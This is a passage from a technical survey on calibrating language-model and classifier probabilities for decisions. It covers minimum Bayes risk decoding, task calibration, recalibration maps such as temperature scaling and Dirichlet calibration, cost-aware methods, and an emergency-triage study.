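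Both methods produce one number per question, which isn't enough for many decisions. Suppose a model rates two texts from 0 to 4, with probabilities of $(0.4, 0, 0, 0.3, 0.3)$ for the first and $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0)$ for the second. The top answer for both is 0, with 40% confidence. But if the loss is the distance from the correct rating and both distributions are accurate, the best choice is 3 for the first text and 1 for the second. A user who sees only the top answer and its confidence can't tell the two cases apart. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect ordinary training to calibrate the whole distribution over meanings, because the model would have to learn too many separate adjustments.

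### Answer spaces and minimum Bayes risk decoding

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, keep the whole distribution. They start from an answer space, the set of meanings that matter for a task. It could contain the ratings 0 to 4, or the three choices "call a tool", "ask the user for more information" and "abstain". A function $g$ maps each text to a meaning in this space. If the model generates texts $y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(M)}$ for an input $x$, the estimated probability of the meaning $j$ is its share of the samples:

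$$\hat p_j(x)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf 1\{g(y^{(i)})=j\}.$$

The system then gives the answer with the lowest expected loss under this distribution. This is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a method that originated in machine translation. It is the best-action rule with answers as the actions, and the choice depends on the loss:

| Answer space | Loss | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 1 if wrong, 0 if right | the most probable label |
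| Ratings | distance from the correct rating | the median |
| Sets of items | number of items wrongly included or left out | every item with a probability of at least one half |
| Probability distributions | Kullback–Leibler divergence | the average distribution |

The best answer may not be among the samples. Suppose a question has several correct answers, and the model's three samples are the sets {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}. Each item appears in two of the three, so MBR decoding returns {A, B, C}. If one of the sampled sets is correct and each is equally likely to be, {A, B, C} has one error, while each sampled set has 4/3 errors on average. Methods that work directly with text can't combine answers this way, so they have to choose one of the samples.

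MBR decoding treats the model's distribution as if it were true. In their later paper, Tomov and colleagues propose correcting that distribution first. They call a model task calibrated if its distribution over the answer space is distribution calibrated, with the correct meaning as the outcome. "Task" here refers to the answer space, not the task loss. If the model isn't task calibrated, the ideal map $f^*$ gives the corrected distribution.

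Sampling adds some noise. If a model would choose the rating 4 in 70% of an unlimited number of answers, the share of 4s among 20 samples typically differs from 70% by about 10 percentage points. The ideal map can take the sampled distribution as its input, since that is what the decision rule receives. It then corrects for the average effect of sampling as well as for the model's errors.

### One correction and two different answers

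Suppose a model rates how correct a response is on a scale from 0 to 4. For some texts, it predicts the distribution $q=(0,0,0.1,0.2,0.7)$ over the ratings, while human raters gave those ratings with frequencies $f^*(q)=(0.40,0.05,0.10,0.25,0.20)$. The table shows the expected loss of each possible answer under two loss functions. Absolute error is the distance from the human rating, and exact match counts any rating that differs from the human one as an error.

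| Answer | Model's probability | True frequency | Absolute error expected from $q$ | Actual absolute error | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.80 |

With the raw distribution, the best answer is 4 for both losses. The user expects an absolute error of 0.4 but gets 2.2. With the corrected distribution, they would choose 2, which reduces the error to 1.5. For exact match, the correction changes the choice from 4 to 0 and reduces the error rate from 0.8 to 0.6. The decision loss of miscalibration for these texts is therefore 0.7 under absolute error and 0.2 under exact match.

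The ideal map is the same in both cases, because it only records how often each rating was correct. The user applies the loss afterwards, when choosing an answer. For absolute error, the best answer is 2 because it is never more than two points from the correct rating, even though it is right only 10% of the time. A system that learned only to predict the most common human rating would answer 0 and have an absolute error of 1.8.

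The corrected distribution also works for decisions other than choosing a rating. Suppose a website hides responses with more than a 30% chance of being rated 0 or 1. This chance is zero under the raw distribution but 45% under the corrected one, so the website should hide them.

### Why acting on the corrected distribution is optimal

Tomov and colleagues use a result from decision theory, which they credit to Noarov and Roth, to show that this procedure has the lowest average loss of any rule that uses only the output distribution. Let $Y$ be the correct answer and let $\delta'$ be any competing rule that maps output distributions to actions. The proof has four steps.

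1. Sort the inputs by output distribution. The average loss of the competing rule is the average over these groups, weighted by how common each group is:

$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(Y,\delta'(\hat p(X)))\big]=\sum_q\Pr[\hat p(X)=q]\;\mathbb E\big[\ell(Y,\delta'(q))\mid\hat p(X)=q\big].$$

2. Within a group, the rule always sees the same $q$, so it always takes the same action. The correct answers in the group have the frequencies $f^*(q)$, by the definition of the ideal map. The group's average loss is therefore

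$$\sum_j f^*_j(q)\,\ell(j,\delta'(q)).$$

3. The best action under $f^*(q)$ is by definition the one that makes this sum as small as possible, so

$$\sum_j f^*_j(q)\,\ell(j,\delta'(q))\;\ge\;\sum_j f^*_j(q)\,\ell\big(j,\delta_\ell(f^*(q))\big).$$

4. This holds in every group, so it also holds for the weighted average:

$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(Y,\delta'(\hat p(X)))\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[\ell\big(Y,\delta_\ell(f^*(\hat p(X)))\big)\big].$$

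In the ratings example under absolute error, the third step compares a loss of 1.5 with the loss of any other answer. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because its expected loss is an average of the losses in the table.

The inequality also holds for any subset of the groups. For example, the corrected distributions may lead to various ratings for the texts that would receive a 4 from the raw distributions, but the average loss over these texts can't rise.

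The proof holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, because it uses $q$ only to sort the inputs into groups. Suppose a model reversed the rating scale, so that it gave 4 the probability that belonged to 0. After the ideal correction, it would be exactly as useful as an otherwise identical model that used the scale correctly.

The theorem covers every rule that sees only the output distribution. Decision calibration gives a weaker "no regret" guarantee, which compares a user's own rule only with the rules for the other losses in the chosen set.

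The stronger guarantee is also harder to achieve, because the ideal map has a separate value for each distribution the samples can produce. Twenty samples over five ratings can produce 10,626 distributions, most of which would never occur among a few thousand labelled texts.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem assumes that the user knows the ideal map exactly. In practice they have to estimate it from labelled examples. If the losses lie between 0 and $B$, acting on an estimate $\hat f(q)$ instead of $f^*(q)$ adds at most

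$$B\sum_j\big|\hat f_j(q)-f^*_j(q)\big|$$

to the expected loss for inputs with the distribution $q$. A good estimate therefore keeps most of the benefit, but a poor one can do harm. Suppose that for some $q$ the correct rating is 4 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, and that the raw distribution already leads to the right choice, 4, with an absolute error of 1.6. If the user estimates the frequencies from only five examples, there is a 32% chance that at least three of them have a rating of 0. The "corrected" answer is then 0, which has an error of 2.4.

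The frequencies must also stay the same. A map estimated from product reviews may be wrong for medical advice, even where the model gives the same distributions. The labels define what counts as correct, so if the human raters were too harsh, the procedure will reproduce their harshness.

Task calibration also assumes that all inputs share the same discrete set of possible answers. This is true of ratings but not of open questions. One question might have "Paris" and "Lyon" as possible answers and another "1912" and "1914", so there is no common list of outcomes to average over. Semantic calibration avoids this problem because every question has a most common answer. For open questions, task calibration needs a smaller decision that is the same for every question, such as whether to give the most common answer or abstain.

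For questions with several correct answers, Tomov and colleagues calibrate a separate yes-or-no probability for including each candidate. This suits a loss that counts wrong inclusions and omissions, because each candidate adds its own error to the total, but not a loss that requires the whole set to be right. Suppose the correct set is {A} in 35% of cases, {B} in 35% and {A, B} in 30%. A and B each belong to the correct set 65% of the time, so using the separate probabilities leads to choosing {A, B}. That choice minimises the expected number of errors, but it is exactly right in only 30% of cases, compared with 35% for {A} or {B} alone.

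The answer space can also leave out something the user needs. In the ratings example, the system answers 2, although most of the texts the model wrote support a 4. If the user also wants a reason, the model may not have written any text that supports the 2. The ratings alone don't reveal this problem, because $g$ discards the rest of each text.

The rule is optimal only among those that use nothing but the output distribution. Suppose half of the responses in the ratings example contain computer code. The human ratings follow $(0.8,0.1,0.1,0,0)$ for responses with code and $(0,0,0.1,0.5,0.4)$ for the others, which average to the frequencies above. A rule that checks for code could answer 0 for responses with code and 3 for the others. Its absolute error would average 0.4, compared with 1.5 for the best rule that uses only the distribution, and the difference of 1.1 is refinement loss.

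Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that a method with access to a model's internal states might do better. Even greedy decoding, a common method that picks the most probable token at each step, uses token probabilities that the answer distribution doesn't contain. The theorem therefore can't rule out that greedy decoding beats MBR decoding on the corrected distribution. The same limit matters when a human expert makes the final decision, a case that *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024) considers. For example, a doctor who has examined a patient may have good reason to depart from a calibrated prediction.

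Finally, the guarantee concerns the average, and some people may lose from a correction that helps overall. In the example with code, changing the answer from 4 to 2 has opposite effects on the two kinds of response:

| Responses | Absolute error with answer 4 | Absolute error with answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| With code | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Without code | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| All | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The correction nearly doubles the error for responses without code. Anyone responsible for responses both with and without code should check the two groups separately, and can fit a separate map for each if there are enough labels.

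### Ranking answers by reliability

Many systems also have to judge which of their answers are likely to be wrong, for example to send them to a person. In their earlier paper, Tomov and colleagues measure uncertainty by the lowest expected loss under the model's distribution. When a question has a single correct answer, this value can't exceed the average distance between the model's samples and that answer. A high value therefore shows that the samples are far from the correct answer on average, but a low value doesn't show that they are close. For example, a model that always answers 4 has an expected loss of zero even if the correct rating is 0.

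It may seem that calibration should make such a measure better at finding errors. Xia (2026), in *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, argues that this confuses calibration with discrimination, which is how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Xia's examples use a classifier with an overall accuracy of 50% and different ways of assigning confidence to its answers. Where there are two levels of confidence, each applies to half of the images:

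| Confidence → accuracy | Calibrated? | Accuracy on the half with higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 50% for all | yes | no such half |
| 0.6 → 60%, 0.4 → 40% | yes | 60% |
| 0.8 → 80%, 0.2 → 20% | yes | 80% |
| 0.9 → 80%, 0.7 → 20% | no | 80% |

The overconfident assignment in the last row is as good for finding errors as the best calibrated one. Recalibrating it changes 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.2 but doesn't change the order of the answers.

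Recalibrating a model's whole distribution over answers can change which answers it chooses as well as how they rank by confidence, so its decisions can get better while the ranking gets worse. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. For half of them it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and "yes" is right 90% of the time. For the other half it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, but "yes" is right only 10% of the time. The raw model always answers "yes" and is wrong half of the time, with 90% of its errors among the lower-confidence questions. After ideal recalibration, it answers "no" to those questions and is wrong only 10% of the time overall. But it now has 90% confidence in every answer, so its confidence no longer helps to find the remaining errors.

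Tomov and colleagues tested whether the expected loss ranked answers by their actual loss better after task calibration than before. The ranking improved on some tasks, including multiple-choice questions and decisions about calling tools, but got worse on others. They conclude that calibration has no formal implications for ranking. This is true of recalibrated systems in general, but slightly too strong for the ideal map. If the answers stay fixed, $f^*(q)$ gives the true average loss for each output distribution, so no other function of $q$ can order the answers better for someone who wants to keep those with the lowest average loss. The ideal map improves the ranking when the raw order is wrong, for instance if answers with 90% confidence are right less often than those with 70%.

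### Deciding whether to answer

Calibration matters more when the system compares a probability with a threshold set by costs. For the choice between answering and abstaining, Tomov and colleagues use a loss from Wu and colleagues in which a right answer gains 1, a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$ and abstaining gains nothing. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected gain from giving it is

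$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

The system should therefore answer when $p$ is at least $t$. At $t=0.25$, a wrong answer loses a third of what a right one gains, so an answer that is probably wrong can still be worth giving. At $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses three times what a right one gains.

Xia's overconfident classifier shows how much the correction is worth at different thresholds. It has a confidence of 0.9 where its accuracy is 80%, and 0.7 where its accuracy is 20%. The table gives the average gain per image, including those on which the classifier abstains:

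| Threshold $t$ | Loss from a wrong answer | Average gain, raw confidence | Average gain, recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 5.67 | −0.17 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the raw classifier answers in every case, and its gains and losses cancel. After recalibration it answers only the more accurate half. At 0.75 it makes the same choices before and after recalibration. At 0.85 none of its answers is reliable enough to give, but the raw classifier still answers half of the time because its confidence in those cases is 0.9. Recalibration does not change the ranking of the answers, so a test of the ranking would not detect any of these differences.

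A user with labelled examples could instead move the threshold on the raw confidence, here to 0.8 for $t=0.5$. But as Xia points out, calibrated probabilities let users set the threshold without labels of their own.

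## Fitting the recalibration map

Users have to estimate the ideal map from labelled cases. With two outcomes and 20 samples per question, the samples can produce only 21 different distributions, so a few thousand labelled cases may be enough to count how often each outcome follows each distribution. With five ratings, most of the possible distributions would never occur in the labelled cases. Users therefore usually choose a formula with a few adjustable numbers and fit those numbers to all the cases together, so that each case also helps estimate the map for similar distributions.

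### From labelled cases to a map

Tomov and colleagues fit the map for a language model as follows:

1. Collect questions with known correct answers, and reduce each correct answer to its meaning in the answer space, such as a rating of 3.
2. Sample 20 answers to each question from the model and reduce them in the same way.
3. Count how often each meaning occurs. The shares form the output distribution $q$.
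4. Choose the map $f$ with the lowest cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that $f(q)$ gives to the correct answer.
5. Check the map on cases that played no part in the fitting.

They use five-fold cross-validation for the last step. They split the cases into five parts, fit the map on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Sampling from the larger models took up to several days, but fitting the map took only a few minutes.

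A good check of a recalibration map measures task loss as well as calibration. ECE alone isn't enough, because a constant forecast can have an ECE of zero. Recalibration may also fail to reduce costs. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) tested two recalibration methods in a system that passes doubtful cases to a human reviewer. Each method led to lower costs than using the raw confidence for only six of 12 underlying models.

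### What cross-entropy finds

Among inputs with the output distribution $q$, the correct answer is $j$ with frequency $f^*_j(q)$. The average penalty for a map $f$ on these inputs therefore splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_j f^*_j(q)\log f_j(q)=-\sum_j f^*_j(q)\log f^*_j(q)+\sum_j f^*_j(q)\log\frac{f^*_j(q)}{f_j(q)}.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the map. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $f^*(q)$ to $f(q)$, which is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. For example, if the true frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1 and the map returns 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is $0.9\log(0.9/0.8)+0.1\log(0.1/0.2)\approx0.037$. The map with the lowest expected cross-entropy is therefore the one with the lowest average KL divergence from the ideal map. Tomov and colleagues prove this for any family of maps. A map fitted to a limited number of labelled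 cases only approximates this closest map.

The result also limits how much a user can lose by acting on an imperfect map. For losses between 0 and $B$, the bound given earlier is $B$ times the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality limits that sum to $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. A small average divergence therefore limits the extra loss for every user with bounded losses, but the guarantee can be weak, since a divergence of 0.01 still allows an extra loss of $0.14B$.

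### Temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration

Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of each probability by a temperature $\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$f_\tau(q)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\tfrac1\tau\log q\big),\qquad \mathrm{softmax}(z)_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

A temperature above 1 makes the distribution flatter, and one below 1 makes it sharper. Neither changes how the answers rank by probability, but a user whose choice depends on more than the top answer may choose differently. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 to the ratings 0, 1 and 2. A temperature of 2 changes these to about 0.44, 0.33 and 0.23. The most probable rating is still 0, but the median, which is the best answer under absolute error, moves from 0 to 1.

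Temperature scaling can't correct a model that is usually wrong. With two outcomes, a higher temperature moves every probability towards one half but never past it. Suppose a system answers questions when its confidence is at least 25%, and most of its confident answers are wrong. Minimising cross-entropy then produces a high temperature. A temperature of 2 reduces a confidence of 90% to 75%, so the system still gives that answer. The same temperature raises 20% to 33%, so the system also gives an answer it would have withheld. This probably explains why temperature scaling made results worse for all four models on one of the question sets that Tomov and colleagues used.

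Dirichlet calibration can make larger corrections:

$$f_{W,b}(q)=\mathrm{softmax}(W\log q+b).$$

Here $W$ is a $C\times C$ matrix and $b$ is a list of $C$ numbers, so there are $C^2+C$ parameters. Each entry of $b$ raises or lowers the score for one answer. In the example above, adding $\log 2$ to the score for the rating 1 gives about 0.42, 0.46 and 0.12, which makes 1 the most probable rating. The matrix lets the probability of one answer affect the corrected probability of another. If a model has reversed the rating scale, a matrix that reverses the order of the scores corrects the error completely.

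The map has 30 parameters for five ratings but 10,100 for 100 classes, and with that many it can fit accidents of the labelled sample. Guo and colleagues tried the same formula, which they called matrix scaling, and found that it overfitted severely. Dirichlet calibration, as proposed in 2019, adds penalties for large values in $b$ and large off-diagonal entries in $W$. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, apply temperature scaling first, then fit corrections to it, with separate penalties for the diagonal entries, the off-diagonal entries and $b$. These penalties shrink as the number of labelled cases grows, so the result stays close to temperature scaling when there are few cases and can use the full matrix when there are many.

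The same paper explains why a single temperature is often too simple. Suppose the inputs in each of two classes follow a normal distribution, with different variances, and the classifier is a logistic regression. The ideal map is then a quadratic function of the log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. Temperature scaling can only multiply the log odds by a constant. Platt scaling, an older method for two classes, can also add a constant, but neither method can produce the quadratic term.

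Binning and isotonic regression fit the map without assuming a formula for it. Binning replaces each probability with how often the outcome occurred among similar predictions, while isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Both work most naturally with two outcomes. With more, a common approach is to fit a separate map for each outcome and rescale the results to sum to one, but this doesn't account for how the errors for different outcomes are related.

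*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. Smooth maps did better than binning, and methods designed for several classes were essential when a task had many classes. General-purpose models such as boosted trees were not competitive as recalibration maps. The comparison used proper scores rather than the losses from particular decisions. Isotonic regression gave larger gains than Platt scaling and three other methods in the hate-speech experiments of Perez-Lebel and colleagues, which did measure decisions. A user with a two-outcome task therefore has reason to try both smooth maps and isotonic regression.

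### Answers missing from the samples

Temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration use $\log q$, which is undefined when an answer doesn't appear among the samples. Tomov and colleagues avoid this by adding $10^{-12}$ to every probability. With 20 samples, the logarithm is then $\log 10^{-12}\approx-27.6$ for an answer that never appears, $\log 0.05\approx-3.0$ for one that appears once, and 0 for one that appears every time. Going from zero appearances to one therefore changes the logarithm about eight times as much as going from one to 20.

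The evidence doesn't justify such a large step. If the model gives an answer a 5% probability, that answer is missing from 20 samples 36% of the time. But a single temperature has to suit both steps. Suppose there are two possible answers, and when one never appears among the samples, it is correct 10% of the time. Giving it a 10% probability requires a temperature of about 12.6. At that temperature, an answer that appears once in 20 samples gets a probability of 44%.

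Dirichlet calibration has more parameters to compensate with, but it still multiplies the same logarithms by constants. A simple remedy is to add one imaginary sample of each possible answer before computing the shares. With 20 samples and five possible ratings, an unseen rating then has a share of 1/25 and a rating seen once has 2/25, so their logarithms are −3.2 and −2.5. Isotonic regression avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the shares, and a share of zero is just the lowest value.

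The size of the added constant matters less for a classifier whose probabilities come directly from a network, because those probabilities are rarely exactly zero. Berta and colleagues' software replaces the logarithm of zero with about −90, which would make the problem much worse for distributions estimated from 20 samples.

### When cross-entropy and the task loss disagree

Minimizing cross-entropy gives the map closest to the ideal one on average, but a user's losses may depend on a few cases where the two maps are not close. Consider a yes-or-no outcome and a user who acts when the predicted probability is above $c=0.55$. The model predicts 0.6 for 20% of cases, where the true frequency is 0.5, and 0.8 for the other 80%, where it is 0.9. The user should act only in the second group, but with the raw predictions they act in both. They lose $0.55-0.5=0.05$ per case in the first group, or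 0.01 on average over all cases.

The predictions are too high in the first group and too low in the second. A single temperature can't correct both, because it moves them either away from one half or towards it. The second group is four times as large, so cross-entropy favours a temperature of about 0.67, which moves both predictions up. A temperature slightly above 2 moves them down and brings the first below 0.55. The table compares the results, with a second user who acts above $c=0.7$:

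| Map | 0.6 becomes | 0.8 becomes | Cross-entropy | Decision loss, $c=0.55$ | Decision loss, $c=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.432 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.408 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Temperature 2.1 | 0.548 | 0.66 | 0.526 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Ideal map | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.399 | 0 | 0 |

Fitting to the first user's task loss removes that user's loss of 0.01. But it makes the second user lose 0.16, because they no longer act in the large group, where the event happens 90% of the time. A company that serves only the first user should prefer the temperature of 2.1, even though the resulting probabilities are worse than the raw ones.

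The conflict arises because neither temperature can produce the ideal map. Platt scaling can produce it here because it has a second parameter. Multiplying the log odds by 2.24 and subtracting 0.91 gives 0.5 and 0.9. When the family contains the ideal map and there are enough labelled cases, minimizing cross-entropy gives a map that no task-loss fit can beat for either user. A larger family is therefore worth trying before giving up calibrated probabilities. If there are too few cases to fit one reliably, the user has to choose between the two objectives.

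### Fitting to the task loss

For the user with $c=0.55$, the task loss is 0.01 at every temperature below 2.02, so the gradient is zero there and gradient descent starting from a temperature of 1 doesn't move. The loss is zero between 2.02 and 6.91, and 0.28 at higher temperatures, where the user never acts. Trying a list of values works for a single temperature, but is impractical for the 30 parameters of a Dirichlet map with five ratings.

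The task loss is also the same for every temperature between 2.02 and 6.91, though these temperatures produce very different probabilities. *Optimally Efficient Sequential Calibration of Binary Classifiers to Minimize Classification Error* (2021) proves a more extreme version of this. On a given sample, no never-decreasing map makes fewer weighted errors than the best simple threshold, which turns every score into 0 or 1. Those outputs are no use to someone who weights errors differently.

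Smooth substitutes for the task loss give the search a gradient to follow. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs* (2010) gives conditions under which nearly minimizing a substitute loss guarantees nearly minimal misclassification costs. Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, trained neural networks with Beta losses, which average the costs over a range of thresholds with weights from a Beta distribution. These networks had lower misclassification costs, higher accuracy and lower squared error than networks trained with cross-entropy. The results concern training a whole classifier, so they don't show that Beta losses are better for fitting a small recalibration map. But a Beta loss suits a user who knows the threshold only roughly, since it gives more weight to errors near the plausible thresholds without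 discarding the probabilities.

### Charging more for underprediction

Yang and Bi (2025), in *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers*, put costs into the fitting objective differently. They set a penalty of $C_o$ per unit when a predicted probability is too high and $C_u$ per unit when it is too low. With $C_o=1$ and $C_u=5$, predicting a 70% risk of cancer incurs a penalty of 0.1 if the true risk is 60% and 0.5 if it is 80%. Their expected calibration cost averages these penalties over bins, just as the ECE averages the unweighted gaps.

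They fit temperature scaling by trying 200 temperatures and keeping the one with the lowest expected calibration cost, and fit Platt scaling the same way with 200 pairs of parameters. Their third method, MetaCal, trains 100 classifiers on random resamples of the data, which gives 100 probabilities for each case. From these it picks the probability that minimises the expected charge, which is the 84th smallest when $C_u=5C_o$, and then trains a new model to predict the chosen probabilities.

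These penalties differ from the task loss of a decision. A doctor for whom a missed disease is five times as bad as a needless treatment should treat above a risk of 1/6. A prediction of 70% causes this doctor no loss if the true risk is 60% or 80%, because they would treat at any of these risks. Combining the penalties with the task loss can lead to a worse decision. Suppose the 100 estimates for a patient average 12%, but the 84th smallest is 18%. Expected loss is linear in the probability, so the doctor should use the average and not treat. If MetaCal outputs 18%, the doctor treats, because the greater harm of a miss is counted twice, in the prediction and in the threshold. MetaCal suits cases where an understated risk does harm in itself, for instance by falsely reassuring a patient.

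Yang and Bi tested the methods on five public datasets, with 100 random splits of each. MetaCal lowered the expected calibration cost of decision trees on all five, for example from 0.082 to 0.058 for breast cancer. The cost-aware versions of temperature and Platt scaling did better than no calibration on only two. With random forests, cost-aware Platt scaling had a lower average cost than every method that ignores costs on all five datasets. MetaCal did so on four, but on credit-card defaults it raised the cost from 0.060 without calibration to 0.125.

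They also found that isotonic regression was much worse than no calibration for decision trees, and concluded that ignoring unequal costs can be counterproductive. Their figures suggest another cause. On the credit-card data, isotonic regression raised the expected calibration cost from 0.010 to 0.450. With charges of 1 and 5, this cost is always between one and five times the ECE, so the ECE, which ignores costs, rose from at most 0.010 to at least 0.090. One possible reason is that they fitted the isotonic regression to the same cases as the tree, whose predictions for those cases would look too accurate.

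### Choosing a threshold from reviewed cases

If there are only two actions, a user can keep the raw probabilities and choose the threshold that gave the lowest loss on labelled cases. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) applied this to emergency triage in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They used patient descriptions from an earlier test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, missed about half of the emergencies. Physicians had written the cases, and the earlier researchers had produced 16 versions of each by varying details such as race, sex and barriers to care.

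Yamin and colleagues tested six language models at three reasoning settings each. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a decision. The main analysis covered 576 cases, 64 of them emergencies, and excluded 384 others in which the physicians weren't sure that the patient needed an emergency department immediately. All the models ranked the patients well, giving a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency at least 95% of the time. But most of the probabilities were poorly calibrated.

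If a missed emergency is five times as bad as an unnecessary referral, a user with calibrated probabilities should refer patients whose predicted probability of an emergency is above 1/6. The researchers instead found the threshold for each model that gave the lowest weighted number of errors on the labelled cases. The thresholds differed because the models' probabilities were wrong in different ways.

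The alternative is to state the costs in the prompt and let the model decide. For GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, stating a cost ratio of five or ten raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50% without more unnecessary referrals. The GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated costs closely over most of the range when they used reasoning, but without it GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded to them. The Claude models changed their decisions in the right direction, but by less than the stated costs implied. An external threshold doesn't depend on how well a model follows the instruction.

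The evidence for the chosen thresholds is limited because the researchers assessed them on the same cases they used to choose them. The 64 emergencies also come from only four original descriptions, with 16 versions of each, so a threshold that catches all of them may depend mainly on the description to which the model gives the lowest probability. A hospital would need many more distinct emergencies, and should choose the threshold on one set of descriptions and test it on another.

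Even with good data, a single threshold is only enough to choose between two actions. A user who has to choose among five ratings needs the corrected distribution, or a rule fitted separately for each loss.

### When the costs or the population change

If the relative harms of the errors change, a user with a good recalibration map only has to apply the best-action rule again. For example, if a missed emergency goes from five to ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold on calibrated probabilities falls from 1/6 to 1/11. A user who chose a threshold on the raw probabilities has to use the labelled cases to choose a new one. This takes little work if they kept the cases, but someone who received only the threshold can't do it.

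A change in the population can affect both methods. The simplest change is in how common each outcome is, while the cases within each outcome stay the same. If the frequency of emergencies changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, a user can correct a calibrated probability $p$ to $p'$ without new labelled cases:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

In the triage study, 11% of the 576 cases were emergencies. Suppose a clinic has similar patients but only 2% are emergencies. Correcting for this lower rate reduces a calibrated probability of 30% to about 7%, well below the referral threshold of 1/6. Without the correction, the clinic would refer the patient. It could instead leave the probabilities unchanged and raise the threshold to 55%, but calculating that figure also requires calibrated probabilities, so a clinic with only a threshold on raw probabilities wouldn't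 know how far to move it.

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, consider a hospital that knows its costs but not exactly how common the disease will be. They adjust cross-entropy to average cost-weighted performance over a plausible range of frequencies. They propose this score for evaluating models, but a hospital could also use it to fit a map, giving up some accuracy at implausible thresholds for better decisions at the likely ones.

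The correction formula fails if the patients themselves change, for example if a new disease causes familiar symptoms. The same distribution of outputs then corresponds to different outcome frequencies, and the hospital needs new labelled cases whether it uses a map or a threshold. Yamin and colleagues say that a fixed threshold remains valid only while the model still ranks patients well and its estimates keep the same relation to outcomes. Otherwise the hospital has to estimate the threshold again.

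Errors in the labels can look like a change of population. If reviewers miss some of the positive cases, the map learns frequencies that are too low. *LWCal* (2026) tested a recalibration method for classifiers on tabular data with two kinds of label error. When the errors were equally likely in both directions, recalibration reduced the cross-entropy from 0.448 to 0.367. When the errors were missed positives, it raised the cross-entropy from 0.428 to 0.450, even though the ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.146. Someone who looked only at the ECE would have accepted probabilities that were worse overall. In this second case, a version that makes smaller corrections when the labels seem to contradict the model reduced the cross-entropy to 0.410.

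## Estimating the decision loss of miscalibration from data

The decision loss of miscalibration, or TCE, measures how much recalibrating a model could reduce a user's losses. Its definition uses the true outcome frequencies for each output distribution, which nobody observes. The user has to estimate these frequencies from labelled cases, and errors in them can make the estimated TCE too low or too high.

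### The binned estimate

Tomov and colleagues extend the binning used for the ECE to whole distributions:

1. Divide the space of output distributions into bins of equal volume. For $C$ possible outcomes, they use $4^{C-1}$ bins.
2. Put each labelled case in the bin that contains its output distribution.
3. Record how often each outcome occurred in each bin.
4. For each case, find the best action under its own output distribution and the best action under the bin's frequencies. Compute the expected loss of both actions under the bin's frequencies, and take the difference.
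5. Average these differences over all cases.

If $q_i$ is the output distribution for case $i$ and $\hat r_{B(i)}$ the frequencies in its bin, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{TCE}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_\ell\big(q_i,\hat r_{B(i)}\big).$$

Suppose a person takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 0.3 and has a record of 20 days. With two outcomes there are four bins:

| Bin | Forecasts | Rainy days | Total extra loss |
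|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.2 on five days | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.28, 0.35, 0.4, 0.4, 0.45 | 1 of 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.6 on five days | 4 of 5 | 0 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.9 on five days | 5 of 5 | 0 |

In the second bin it rained 20% of the time, so the person should have left the umbrella at home. They left it when the forecast was 0.28 but took it on the other four days, which added $0.3-0.2=0.1$ to the expected loss each time. The estimated decision loss is $0.4/20=0.02$ per day.

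### Bins that are too wide or too narrow

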